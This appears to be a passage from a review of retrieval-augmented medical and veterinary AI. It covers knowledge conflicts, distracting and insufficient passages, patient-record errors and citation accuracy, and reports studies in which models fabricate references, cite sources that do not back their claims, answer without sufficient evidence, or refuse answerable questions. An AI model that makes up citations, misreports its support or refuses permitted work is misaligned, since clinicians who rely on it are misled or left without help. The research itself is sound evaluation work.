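Training could in principle make a model less likely both to ignore correct passages and to follow wrong ones, because it can learn to tell them apart. This seems to have happened with Meditron3-8B, which beat Llama-3.1-8B, the model it was built from, by 21 points when given a correct document and by 23 when given a wrong one. But a related model, built from Qwen2.5-7B with similar medical training, gained 11 points with correct documents and lost 13 with wrong ones. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, another medical model, was no better than general models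 at spotting absurd treatments.

The effect of general training after the first stage is just as unpredictable. In the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, it reduced Qwen3 models' reliance on memory by 13 points on average. Ministral-3's "instruct" versions relied on memory 21 points more than the base models, while its "reasoning" versions relied on it 5 points less.

*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes with invented outdated versions and used them to write 4,290 patient scenarios. GPT-4o endorsed the current advice 90% of the time but rejected the outdated advice only 39.5% of the time, so a model can evidently know the current advice and still approve the outdated version.

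Retrieval alone made two small models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B, worse at rejecting outdated advice. The team then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. They measured how often each model contradicted itself about the old and new advice. For Llama-3-8B, the rate was 45% with neither method, 70% with retrieval alone, 43% with DPO alone and 26% with both. But the team concedes that a fine-tuned model can memorise a fixed set of advice, so these gains may not carry over to the next guideline.

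*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models on contrasts between old and revised guidelines, describes a case that retrieval handles especially badly. In 2025 the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan after the drug's American approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. A guideline that no longer mentions a drug has no sentence about it to retrieve, so the model's input may contain nothing that contradicts the old recommendation it learned in training.

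*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that simple fine-tuning taught models shortcuts or degraded their stored knowledge, and that models still either ignored the supplied text or relied on it too much.

### Copying and recall inside the model

A language model produces each word through a stack of layers. These layers contain small components called attention heads, which move information from one place in the text to another. Research that Jeripity Venkata summarises found that some heads mainly carry information from the supplied text and others mainly carry recalled facts. If these roles were fixed, developers could weaken the recall heads to make a model follow its documents.

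But "context heads" and "memory heads" can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly, and the effects of adjusting several heads don't simply add together, according to later work that Fouilhé and colleagues describe. *MemoReason* (2026) cites findings that a model's internal activity can predict which source it will use, and that certain "entropy neurons" help to suppress copying from the supplied text.

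The choice also seems to happen late in the model's layers. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the internal state at each layer into a prediction of the next word. In every family of models they tested, the answer from memory and the answer from the passage separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

Mo and colleagues examined how Qwen2.5-7B represents the word "toaster" when altered trials present a toaster as a treatment. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state whether a term stood for a real treatment or an everyday object. It classified the toaster as an object at the first mention, but consistently as a treatment after about six mentions. The classification did not change in this way when the word appeared in randomly chosen sentences from medical trials, so the coherent evidence made the difference. The result covers only one word in one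 small model, but it fits the finding that consistent falsehoods are the most persuasive.

### Context-aware decoding

Developers can also change how the model picks its words. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for each word, once with the passage and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with passage − α × score without passage

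The scores, called logits, are the model's raw ratings of each possible next word. A standard function, softmax, turns the adjusted scores into probabilities. When α is 0, the model writes as usual, and a larger α gives more weight to the passage's effect on the scores.

Suppose the next word is a dose and only two values are in play, 20 from memory and 30 from the passage:

| Dose | Score without passage | Score with passage | Adjusted score (α = 1) |
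|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 |
| 30 mg | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 × 1.6 − 0.5 = 2.7 |

Without the adjustment, the model assigns a higher probability to 20 mg than to the 30 mg given in the passage. The adjustment raises the probability of 30 mg from 40% to 85%, which corrects an error if 30 mg is the right dose but introduces one if it is a misprint.

The method doubles the computation, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes, and it needs the model's raw scores, which the developer may not have for a commercial model. More seriously, it assumes the passage is right. It can also disrupt the text when memory and passage already agree, according to *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026). That paper proposes adjusting the balance at each word according to signs of conflict, and *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through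 Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) likewise tries to detect a conflict first. However, detecting a conflict doesn't show whether the memory or the passage is right.

Wu, Wu and Zou tried using confidence to decide. Their program compared how confident the model was with and without the passage, relative to its usual confidence in each setting, and kept the more confident answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a wrong passage fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while errors from keeping a wrong memory rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. (These percentages have a larger denominator than the 60.8% above, so the two sets aren't comparable.)

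These shifts removed more errors than they added in a test with many deliberately wrong passages, but they could easily add more than they remove in a well-kept corpus. If wrong passages caused only one conflict in ten, the same shifts would add about three errors for every one they removed.

### What the model should do

A model should follow a new guideline but question a dose misprinted at ten times the correct amount. In both cases, the passage differs from the model's memory, and a rule based on the size of the difference won't separate them. For the cat on meloxicam, the lowest daily dose in the feline guidelines is a fifth of the dose on the European label. Both figures are genuine, but they differ by as much as a remembered dose and a fivefold misprint of it.

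The passage's source and condition are more useful clues. A dated guideline from a known body that explicitly replaces earlier advice deserves more trust than an isolated number in a damaged table. The direction of the difference also matters. If a passage gave the cat's maintenance dose as 0.5 mg/kg instead of 0.05, following it could kill her, whereas asking the vet would take a few seconds.

Mo and colleagues decline to say how a model should treat every improbable source, but they think warnings in the prompt won't be enough without changes to training. Two of Sun and colleagues' tasks required the model to present both answers and explain that they conflict. Doing both is probably the best default for doses and contraindications. For the misprint, the assistant would report that the retrieved passage gives 0.5 mg/kg, ten times the dose it would otherwise state, and advise the vet to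 check the original document before giving the drug.

Silently correcting the misprinted dose would be safer for the cat than silently copying it. But if the assistant writes 0.05 mg/kg and cites the passage, a vet who checks the citation will find a dose ten times higher and no explanation.

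## When retrieved passages are irrelevant, incomplete, outdated or contradictory

Many retrieved passages don't contain an answer, so they can't create a knowledge conflict. In the Yale-led audit, Kim and colleagues found that barely a fifth of retrieved passages supported any essential fact. The model still receives the unhelpful passages, usually with an instruction to answer from them.

### Near misses

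A passage on a closely related topic can mislead a model more easily than one on an unrelated topic, because it contains details that fit the question. If a vet asks for a cat's meloxicam dose and the search returns a passage about dogs, the passage has the right drug, a figure in mg/kg and a schedule, all of which the model can copy into its answer. Adult doses do the same harm in questions about children, as do passages about a related disease. In one case, a passage on salivary cysts misled a model about a Chihuahua's lump.

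Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, put a number on this. They gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage held no answer:

distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE"

If a model has a 30% chance of abstaining when given the dog passage, that passage has a distracting effect of 0.7. Across seven open models, irrelevant passages near the top of a search ranking were more distracting than those lower down, and adding a reranker moved even more distracting ones to the top. This is probably because an irrelevant passage that a reranker scores highly looks like an answer, which also misleads the model. Better search should return fewer irrelevant passages, but those it does return will be more distracting.

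Including the correct passage only partly protects a model from distracting ones. When Amiraz and colleagues put a highly distracting passage beside the correct one, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. In one case, Falcon-3-3B, a small model, answered that Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though one passage in its input described this as a misconception and another gave the correct answer.

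This matters in medicine because clinical text often mentions wrong answers to reject or qualify them. Textbooks list diseases that resemble the one in question, and guidelines describe treatments they advise against. Among the passages the team had a model write, those that suggested a wrong answer but marked it as uncertain were the most distracting on average, and those that only covered a related topic were the least distracting.

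Newer tests differ on the size of the effect. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a near-miss text for each question. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) used real documents. They took 270 questions about long reports and added either documents on the same topic or equally long ones chosen regardless of topic, after checking that none contained the answer. The table shows one of the retrieval tests from *Lost in the Noise* and the *MUDDLE* results with four added documents.

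| Study | Model | Score, nothing added | Score, random text added | Score, near-miss text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Jo and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Lee, Jo and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| Lee, Jo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| Luo and colleagues | gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Luo and colleagues | grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |
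| Luo and colleagues | gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |

Near misses lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 51 points, but random text hurt DeepSeek-R1 more. With real documents, all the effects were small, and only gpt-5-mini showed a clear difference between near misses and random text. The distractors probably explain part of the contrast, since a text written to fit a question is more likely to mislead a model than a report on the same subject. Clinical and veterinary corpora may fall in between. A drug reference can give the doses for dogs, cats and ferrets in neighbouring paragraphs, so a dose for the wrong species can be a very close near miss.

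Unrelated text can also reduce accuracy on medical questions. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) selected 100 yes/no/maybe research questions for which an automated judge found that the search had returned enough to answer, then mixed in 20 unrelated documents. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy with BM25 search fell from 66% to 26%, below the 41% it scored with no documents.

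That sharp drop is hard to interpret. Random guessing among three options would score about 33%, so the extra text may have led the model to favour one wrong option or produce unusable output. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may perform better.

*Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) tested a maternal-health assistant that runs on a phone. Its search can return passages that share terms with the question but don't cover the action the user asked about. Better search wouldn't fix every failure, because in one case the assistant had a relevant passage on cholestasis, a liver condition of pregnancy, and still needed to apply the advice in it.

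Telling a model to ignore distractions does little. Lee, Jo and colleagues found that such prompts raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 24.6 to 25.0 with near-miss text, while training that rewarded the model for picking out the helpful information raised it to 33.4. They also found that accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer about noisy input, so longer reasoning is not a reliable fix.

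Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on highly distracting passages. When none of the passages held the answer, its accuracy rose from 12.8% to 32.0% on one set of questions. The model must have drawn most of those correct answers from memory, which is useful on a general-knowledge test like this one. In a clinic, however, it would often be better for the model to report that the documents don't contain the answer.

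### Relevant but not sufficient

A passage can cover the right drug, species and disease and still not answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed testing for sufficiency instead of relevance. Context is sufficient if a careful reader could answer the question from it alone. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* argues that relevance by itself is the wrong thing to measure. For the cat with kidney disease, a passage that gives only the feline dose range is relevant but insufficient. A sufficient passage can still be wrong, for example if it misprints the dose.

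Insufficient passages can be worse than none. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) report in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that Joren and colleagues found the rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Related text probably makes a model more likely to answer a question it would otherwise have declined.

Chen and colleagues then tested 12 open models on 600 questions, half of which could be answered from the supplied passages. They told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the passages didn't contain the answer. The table shows five of the models.

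| Model | Answered although the passages were insufficient | Refused although the passages were sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82.7% | 3.0% |

Even the best model answered 40% of the questions it should have declined. Qwen3-14B did almost as well, but partly because it declined more questions overall, including over a quarter of those it could have answered. A developer who measured only the result in the first column would prefer it to Qwen3-32B, but clinicians might soon stop using it.

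These were fairly small models and general-knowledge questions, but larger models also have trouble. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that most models abstained when a passage was plainly incomplete. But when a question was ambiguous and general knowledge could supply an answer, they often used that knowledge instead of abstaining. This can easily happen with medical questions, because a model's training data nearly always includes something about the drug or the disease.

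Telling small models to abstain can work when the passages lack the answer, but it protects poorly against misleading passages, according to earlier work summarised in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026). *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested a hard case of the second kind. The researchers replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and put that passage among four that had no answer. The right response was to abstain, but with no correct answer in the other passages, a model could detect the error only from what it had learned in training.

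Evidence can fall short in several ways that call for different responses. In the cat's case, the passages might cover the dose but not the kidney disease, or describe how meloxicam works in cats without giving a dose. Or the dose range might be in one passage and the condition about stable disease in another, so that the model has to combine them.

Retrieval often fails when the answer is split across passages. *From PDF to Evidence* (2026) describes a search for the drug options in two types of lung cancer. The guideline put the two types on separate branches of a decision chart, no single passage covered both, and the search never returned the page with the chart.

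Most tests mark an answer as either given or withheld. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* points out that some questions need a partial answer, because the passages settle only part of what the user asked. An assistant with only the feline dose passage should give the range and say that it found nothing on kidney disease, rather than withhold useful evidence or make up the rest.

Passages that name only a broader category can also mislead a model. *CLADE* (2026) tests whether a model stops abstaining and guesses when the evidence covers a family but not the specific member in question. In a clinic, the question might be about meloxicam when the passage covers only NSAIDs in general. The passage's general warnings would still be useful, but they wouldn't include a dose for meloxicam.

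Missing information doesn't always prevent an answer. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) builds incomplete clinical cases around scores such as CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk. Heart failure, high blood pressure and an age of 75 or over each add one point. If a decision requires two points, a patient with heart failure and high blood pressure already has them at any age, so an assistant that still asks for the age is being cautious without making the decision safer.

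A system can also check for gaps before the model writes anything. Chen and colleagues built a small program called RINSE, which scores the passages on whether they cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether a small language model judges them sufficient together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, it scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model. If the score is low, the software can search again or warn the user.

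Choosing between two sets of passages is easier than the real task, though, because a clinical system gets only one set and has to determine whether it is good enough. The developer must therefore pick a cut-off, and a strict one brings back the needless refusals.

### Too much text

Sending the model more passages lowers the risk that something is missing, but it also gives the model more text to search. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that models were most accurate when the evidence was near the start or end of their input and least accurate when it was in the middle, an effect now known as "lost in the middle". Accuracy also fell as the input grew, as Luo and colleagues recount.

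Length alone now seems to reduce accuracy much less than it used to. In *MUDDLE*, adding four unrelated documents roughly tripled the typical input, from about 116,000 characters to 362,000, but lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by only 1.5 points. *MUDDLE* kept the source document in the same place for every model and didn't compare positions, so it doesn't show whether models now reliably use information in the middle of a long input.

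The best number of passages also depends on the model. Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave models between one and 50 PubMed abstracts to answer exam-style medical questions. Mistral-7B got steadily worse beyond three abstracts, while Llama-3.1-70B did best with 25 or more.

Both of these tests used short answers, which may not show whether a model that found the main fact in a long document overlooked the minor ones. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) compared treatment plans that models wrote from the right excerpt of a guideline with plans they wrote from the whole guideline.

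| Error in the plan | With the right excerpt | With the whole guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a secondary screen, check or supportive measure | 0.96% | 2.55% |
| Postponed or downgraded something the guideline required at once | 1.04% | 1.58% |

In one case, an older hospital patient had dangerously high sodium and neurological changes. The model ordered urgent brain imaging, as the guideline required, when it was given the excerpt on complications. When given the whole guideline, most of which was about calculating fluids, it handled the sodium and blood sugar correctly but left out the scan. The error rates are low in both columns, but a clinician will rarely notice a missing scan in an otherwise correct plan.

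### Old and conflicting sources

The usual search scores don't factor in a document's age, so an abstract from 1995 can outrank last year's guideline if its wording is closer to the question. A retracted paper keeps its original text and ranks as high as it did before retraction, unless the developer removes it or labels it as retracted.

AI agents that run their own searches can fail in the same way. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) had agents answer clinical questions from published evidence. In 17 of 20 sampled failures by agents with open access to sources, the agent had missed the current review of the evidence and relied on earlier or other sources. Such an answer can represent its sources accurately and still be out of date.

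Contradictory sources cause a separate problem, which researchers have found difficult to isolate. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) asked five open models questions about medicines and scored their answers against Australian patient leaflets. Each time, the models received five PubMed abstracts, chosen because they best matched the question, most contradicted the other abstracts found, or contradicted them least.

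Javadi and colleagues report that the answers' overlap with the leaflets' wording fell by an average of 18.2% with the most contradictory abstracts, but the scores in their table show a fall of about 12%. Overlap also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of the loss probably came from no longer using the best-matching abstracts, and contradiction itself may have added only a few points. Word overlap is also a weak measure of whether advice about a medicine is right.

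The effect is much larger when the documents support the wrong answer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), three fairly small models answered neutrally worded health questions with 91% to 93% accuracy with helpful documents and 58% to 64% with harmful ones. The wording of the question also mattered. With harmful documents, one model's accuracy was 62% on neutral questions but 84% on questions that leaned towards the correct answer. A vet who asks "Is it safe to continue meloxicam?" might therefore get a different answer from one who asks "Isn't meloxicam contraindicated?", even if the search returns the same passages.

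### What to tell the cat's vet

In the meloxicam case, each source may be correct within its own scope. The American and European labels differ because two regulators approved different uses, and only the European one applies to a vet in Ireland. The more important difference is between the European label, which sets out the approved use, and the feline guidelines, which advise on what a vet may reasonably do after assessing the individual cat. The research reviews add some doubt about long-term safety.

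Counting sources would be a poor way to decide. A search might return the European label, the American label, the FDA's page and the feline guidelines, with three documents against the drug and one for it. But two of those three are American and don't govern prescribing in Ireland. Averaging two recommended doses would be worse, because neither source recommends the result.

The assistant should tell the vet that the sources disagree, and why. A good answer might read:

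> The 2024 feline guidelines allow long-term meloxicam in cats with stable kidney disease after individual assessment, at the lowest dose that works within 0.01 to 0.05 mg/kg a day. For a 4 kg cat, that is 0.04 to 0.2 mg a day, or 0.08 to 0.4 ml of the 0.5 mg/ml cat suspension. The European label, which applies in Ireland, rules out meloxicam in cats with impaired kidney function, so the owner should know that continuing it would go against the label. The guidelines recommend laboratory tests at least every six months. If the kidney disease has become unstable, the cat should not have the drug.

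This answer gives the vet the information needed to make the decision but leaves the decision to them. It omits the American label, although an assistant might mention the boxed warning. If the vet practised in Ohio, the American restrictions would have to come first.

### Patient records

The answer also depends on the cat's record, which lists her kidney disease as unchanged for a year. Records are harder to search than guidelines because nobody edits them into one consistent document. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* that discussions of AI errors focus too much on made-up content and too little on patient data that the search misses.

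Even when the search finds the right entry, a model can misread it. Suppose the cat's record has four common faults:

| What the record contains | What a model may write | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| A January note, "kidney values stable", which staff copied into the next three visits | "Four visits confirm stable kidney function." | One assessment, in January |
| A medication list with 0.05 mg/kg, and a later note that lowers the dose to 0.02 | "Her current dose is 0.05 mg/kg." | 0.02 mg/kg since the later note |
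| A normal creatinine result (a kidney test) with no date | "Her latest creatinine is normal." | A normal result from an unknown date |
| No blood pressure reading | "Her blood pressure is normal." | Nothing about her blood pressure |

Copied notes all match the question equally well, so they can fill the top places in the ranking and push out a newer result. They also give the model several passages that agree, which makes it more likely to repeat their content even when it is wrong. The outdated medication list is hard to detect because the change is in another note and nothing on the list marks it as replaced. Splitting documents into passages can make both problems worse by separating a statement from the date at the top of its page.

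Missing findings are ambiguous even to people, because clinicians often leave out normal results and also leave out anything they didn't check. The safe way to describe a missing finding is "not recorded".

Models often fail to say when the evidence is insufficient. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) had AI agents search patient charts and label whether the evidence supported a statement, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. When the correct label was "insufficient evidence" and the agent had retrieved the right visit, it chose that label only 29% to 51% of the time, depending on the model and on whether it had extra guidance. Some of these errors may still have been search failures, because an agent could find the visit without finding everything linked to it.

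The main model labelled 226 of these cases correctly in one version of the test and wrongly in the other. For diagnoses, test results and other observations, it nearly always switched to "supported" (169 of 173 cases). For vaccinations, it switched to "refuted" in 40 cases and "conflicting" in the other 13, which suggests that it often treated a missing vaccination entry as evidence that nobody had given the vaccine. That inference is risky for both people and animals, because another clinic may have given it.

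Developers can prevent some of these errors without a better model. Software can remove duplicate notes and keep the earliest date, attach a date to every passage, and show the model the latest change to each prescription. It can also check directly whether a value exists, which is more reliable than using a model to detect that it is missing.

For the cat, the most important detail is the date of her last kidney test. If staff copied "no change in a year" from last spring's note, nobody knows whether her disease is still stable, and the guidelines' permission to continue meloxicam may no longer apply. The assistant should give the date of that test before any dose, or say that it couldn't find one.

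## Whether cited sources support the claims attached to them

A vet will probably judge an answer partly by its citations. Each cited source must exist and support the claim attached to it. Software can check that a source exists by looking up its title or opening its link. Checking for support takes longer because someone has to read the source, and even a real paper on the right topic may not back the claim.

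*Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, also allows for the reverse case, in which a link opens a different page from the one cited but that page still contains the information. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds a third test, whether the source suits the user's situation. The American label for meloxicam exists and supports the claim that cats should have only one dose, but it doesn't govern prescribing in Ireland.

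### Citation precision and recall

Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that their citations fully back. Citation precision is the share of its citations that back the claim next to them. *MedCite* (2025), a framework for medical answers with citations, scores both. Suppose the assistant gives the vet these four sentences:

| Claim | Sources cited | Do they back the claim? |
|---|---|---|
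| 1. Feline guidelines allow cautious use of meloxicam in cats with stable kidney disease. | AAFP summary, dvm360 article | Both do |
| 2. The European label rules out meloxicam in cats with impaired kidney function. | European label, American package insert | Only the European label does |
| 3. Cats on long-term treatment should have laboratory tests at least every six months. | European label | No, it mentions only regular intervals |
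| 4. Meloxicam has a narrow safety margin in cats. | None | No citation |

Two of the four claims are fully supported by their citations, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations support the claim they are attached to, so citation precision is 60%. All four claims are true, but neither score measures that.

A developer can raise either score without making the answer much better. Deleting the citation after claim 3 would raise precision to 75% and leave recall at 50%. Citing all four documents after every claim would raise recall to 100%, but precision would fall and the vet would have to search four documents to check each sentence.

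### SourceCheckup

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built an automated test of citation support called SourceCheckup. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a question from each of 1,200 web pages. A third of the pages come from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, a third from UpToDate and a third from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors.
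2. Each system under test writes a short answer with a list of links.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate statements. For example, a sentence that gives the rate of a disease in men and in women becomes two statements.
4. Software downloads the linked pages.
5. GPT-4 compares every statement with every page cited in the same answer. Three statements and two pages need six comparisons. A statement counts as supported if at least one page backs it.

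The last rule makes the statement score a lenient version of citation recall, because a page cited for one claim can count as support for another. Claim 3 about the cat would pass, since the AAFP summary cited after claim 1 recommends tests every six months.

Doctors checked each task GPT-4 performed. One doctor found that all 100 sampled questions made sense and that GPT-4 had missed six statements when it split 72 answers into 330. Three doctors then judged whether the page supported the statement in 284 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors on 81% to 88% of the pairs, and the doctors agreed with one another on 85.2% on average, so GPT-4 was about as reliable as one more doctor. It agreed with the doctors' majority verdict on 88.0% of the pairs, but it is easier to agree with a majority than with an individual.

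The table gives the results from the 2024 preprint. *Nature Communications* published the final version in 2025.

| System | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers fully supported | Working links that supported nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% | 43.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% | 64.6% |
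| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% | 64.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% | 67.8% |

Web search almost eliminated dead links, but 31% of GPT-4's statements still had no support, partly because more than 20% of its answers gave no sources despite an instruction to include them. With search, GPT-4's sources fully supported close to 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions but only about 30% of its answers to the r/AskDocs questions, which are more like what patients really ask.

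### Newer models

These models are now far out of date. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer ones against a stricter standard. Each model had to follow every claim with a word-for-word quote from a guideline, and the quote alone had to support the whole claim. The 222 questions came from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and every model received the same retrieved sections.

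Software checked that each quote appeared in the cited section. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged whether the quote fully backed the claim. Two members of the team labelled 70 cases without seeing these verdicts, and their labels agreed closely with the judge's (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). When a claim had only partial backing, the judge also looked for the missing evidence in the sections the model had read. The table shows eight of the models.

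| Model | Claims with an accurate quote | Claims the quote fully backed | Claims fully backed after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
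| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 copied its quotes almost perfectly, but they fully backed only 37% of its claims. Most of the missing evidence was elsewhere in the sections it had read, so its main fault was quoting too little. Claude's long sentences explain part of the shortfall, but GPT-5.4 did better at every sentence length. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to quote support for every point in a sentence, most of them improved, but all still left some claims without full support.

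Short quotes matter to a busy reader because a quote is meant to save them from opening the guideline. The last column is closer to what SourceCheckup measured, and by that standard the best models have improved greatly. But the conditions were also easier, because GPT-4o-mini wrote every question from a section of the guidelines, and another model picked the sections in advance, so the tested models did no searching.

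### How claims go beyond their sources

Across the 14 models, only two of 7,049 claims with an accurate quote contradicted it. Another 3,145 went beyond their quotes, and 87% of these only added something. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be counselled about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote included the dose and the purpose but not the week. The week may well be right, but the reader can't confirm it from the quote.

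About 9% of the claims not fully supported by their sources overstated the strength of a recommendation, for example by changing "should" to "must". About 4% widened the population, for example by applying advice for people with diabetes to everyone. Twelve claims presented an association as a cause. These errors are less common than added details but probably more dangerous, because they can change which patients get a treatment while the claim still closely resembles the source.

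An answer could easily make the same errors with the meloxicam sources. "Meloxicam is harmless to cats' kidneys" would overstate the study in which the usual kidney measures did not worsen but protein in the urine rose. "Cats with kidney disease can take meloxicam" leaves out the word "stable", which is in the feline guidelines. A figure applied to the wrong species is harder to catch. If an answer about a cat reads "the maintenance dose is 0.1 mg/kg a day" and cites the European label for dogs, the source is real and supports the sentence as written, so a checker would have to know that the patient is a cat to notice the error.

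Even experts disagree about what counts as support. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), one source stated that a drug was not recommended if the patient's eGFR, a measure of kidney function, was below 30. The model cited it for the claim that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose adjustment. Physicians accepted 82% of such one-step inferences, and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. Rejecting the inference seems safer here, because a drug may need a lower dose well before kidney function is poor enough to rule it out.

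People make these errors too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* found that medical papers misrepresented their sources in 12.7% of citations in one group of studies and 21.5% in another. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check whether an article supports a claim and ran it on about 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines. It flagged about 5% as contradicted by their source. Two annotators reviewed 100 of the flagged cases and confirmed 32, of which 17 concerned how well a treatment works. If an assistant repeats one of these sentences and cites the guideline, the guideline will support the claim even though it misrepresents its own source.

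### References written from memory

Without retrieval, many references fail even the first test. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three models for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening brain conditions. They switched off web search and told the models not to make anything up. Two experts looked up all 300 references without knowing which model had written them.

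| Model | References with any error | References that did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

The errors were hard to predict. Grok-4 made none in its ten references on raised pressure in the skull, while GPT-5.3 got nine wrong on that topic. But Grok-4 got every reference wrong on two other topics.

Rates also vary widely between studies. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 7.1% of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines were fabricated, but only 49.3% were correct in every detail. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, researchers could not verify 15 of 45 references, but all 15 came from a single output.

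A working link is weak evidence that a reference is real. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* examined 33 fabricated references for which GPT-4o had supplied a DOI, a paper's permanent identifier. In 21 cases, the DOI led to a real but unrelated article.

Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 40 medical questions. When the prompt asked for PubMed ID numbers as citations, every number led to a real article, but 96% of GPT-4o's claims and 86% of GPT-5's had no support in the cited article. PubMed numbers its articles in sequence, so a model can easily produce a valid number by chance. When the prompt asked for ordinary reference styles, 45% to 83% of citations matched a PubMed article, and roughly half of the claims with a match still lacked support. These rates are approximate because the model that checked the claims read only titles and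 abstracts and was right about 75% of the time on this set of questions.

The ability to search doesn't guarantee real references either. In *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues (2026) asked four free chatbots for 90 articles each. Grok supplied 71 that exactly matched a real article. Perplexity, which is built around web search, supplied only 11, partly because it often listed other kinds of source.

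Fabricated references are also entering the literature that assistants search. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one in 277 papers that PubMed indexed in early 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. An assistant could therefore cite a nonexistent paper by copying the reference from a real passage.

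### Requiring a citation for every claim

Developers often try to get better-supported claims by telling the model to cite a source for each one. Pawlik and Deniziak (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, tested this with six fairly small open models on 500 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models answered from memory, and then with textbook passages under three prompts: a neutral one, one that required a citation for every claim, and one that required long step-by-step clinical reasoning.

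With passages and either of the first two prompts, the models generally answered more questions correctly than they did from memory. Gemma 2 27B gained the most, at 41.2 percentage points, while Llama 3.1's gain with required citations could be due to chance. These gains don't show that the citation rule helped, because the models working from memory also lacked the passages. The long-reasoning prompt lowered accuracy in every model.

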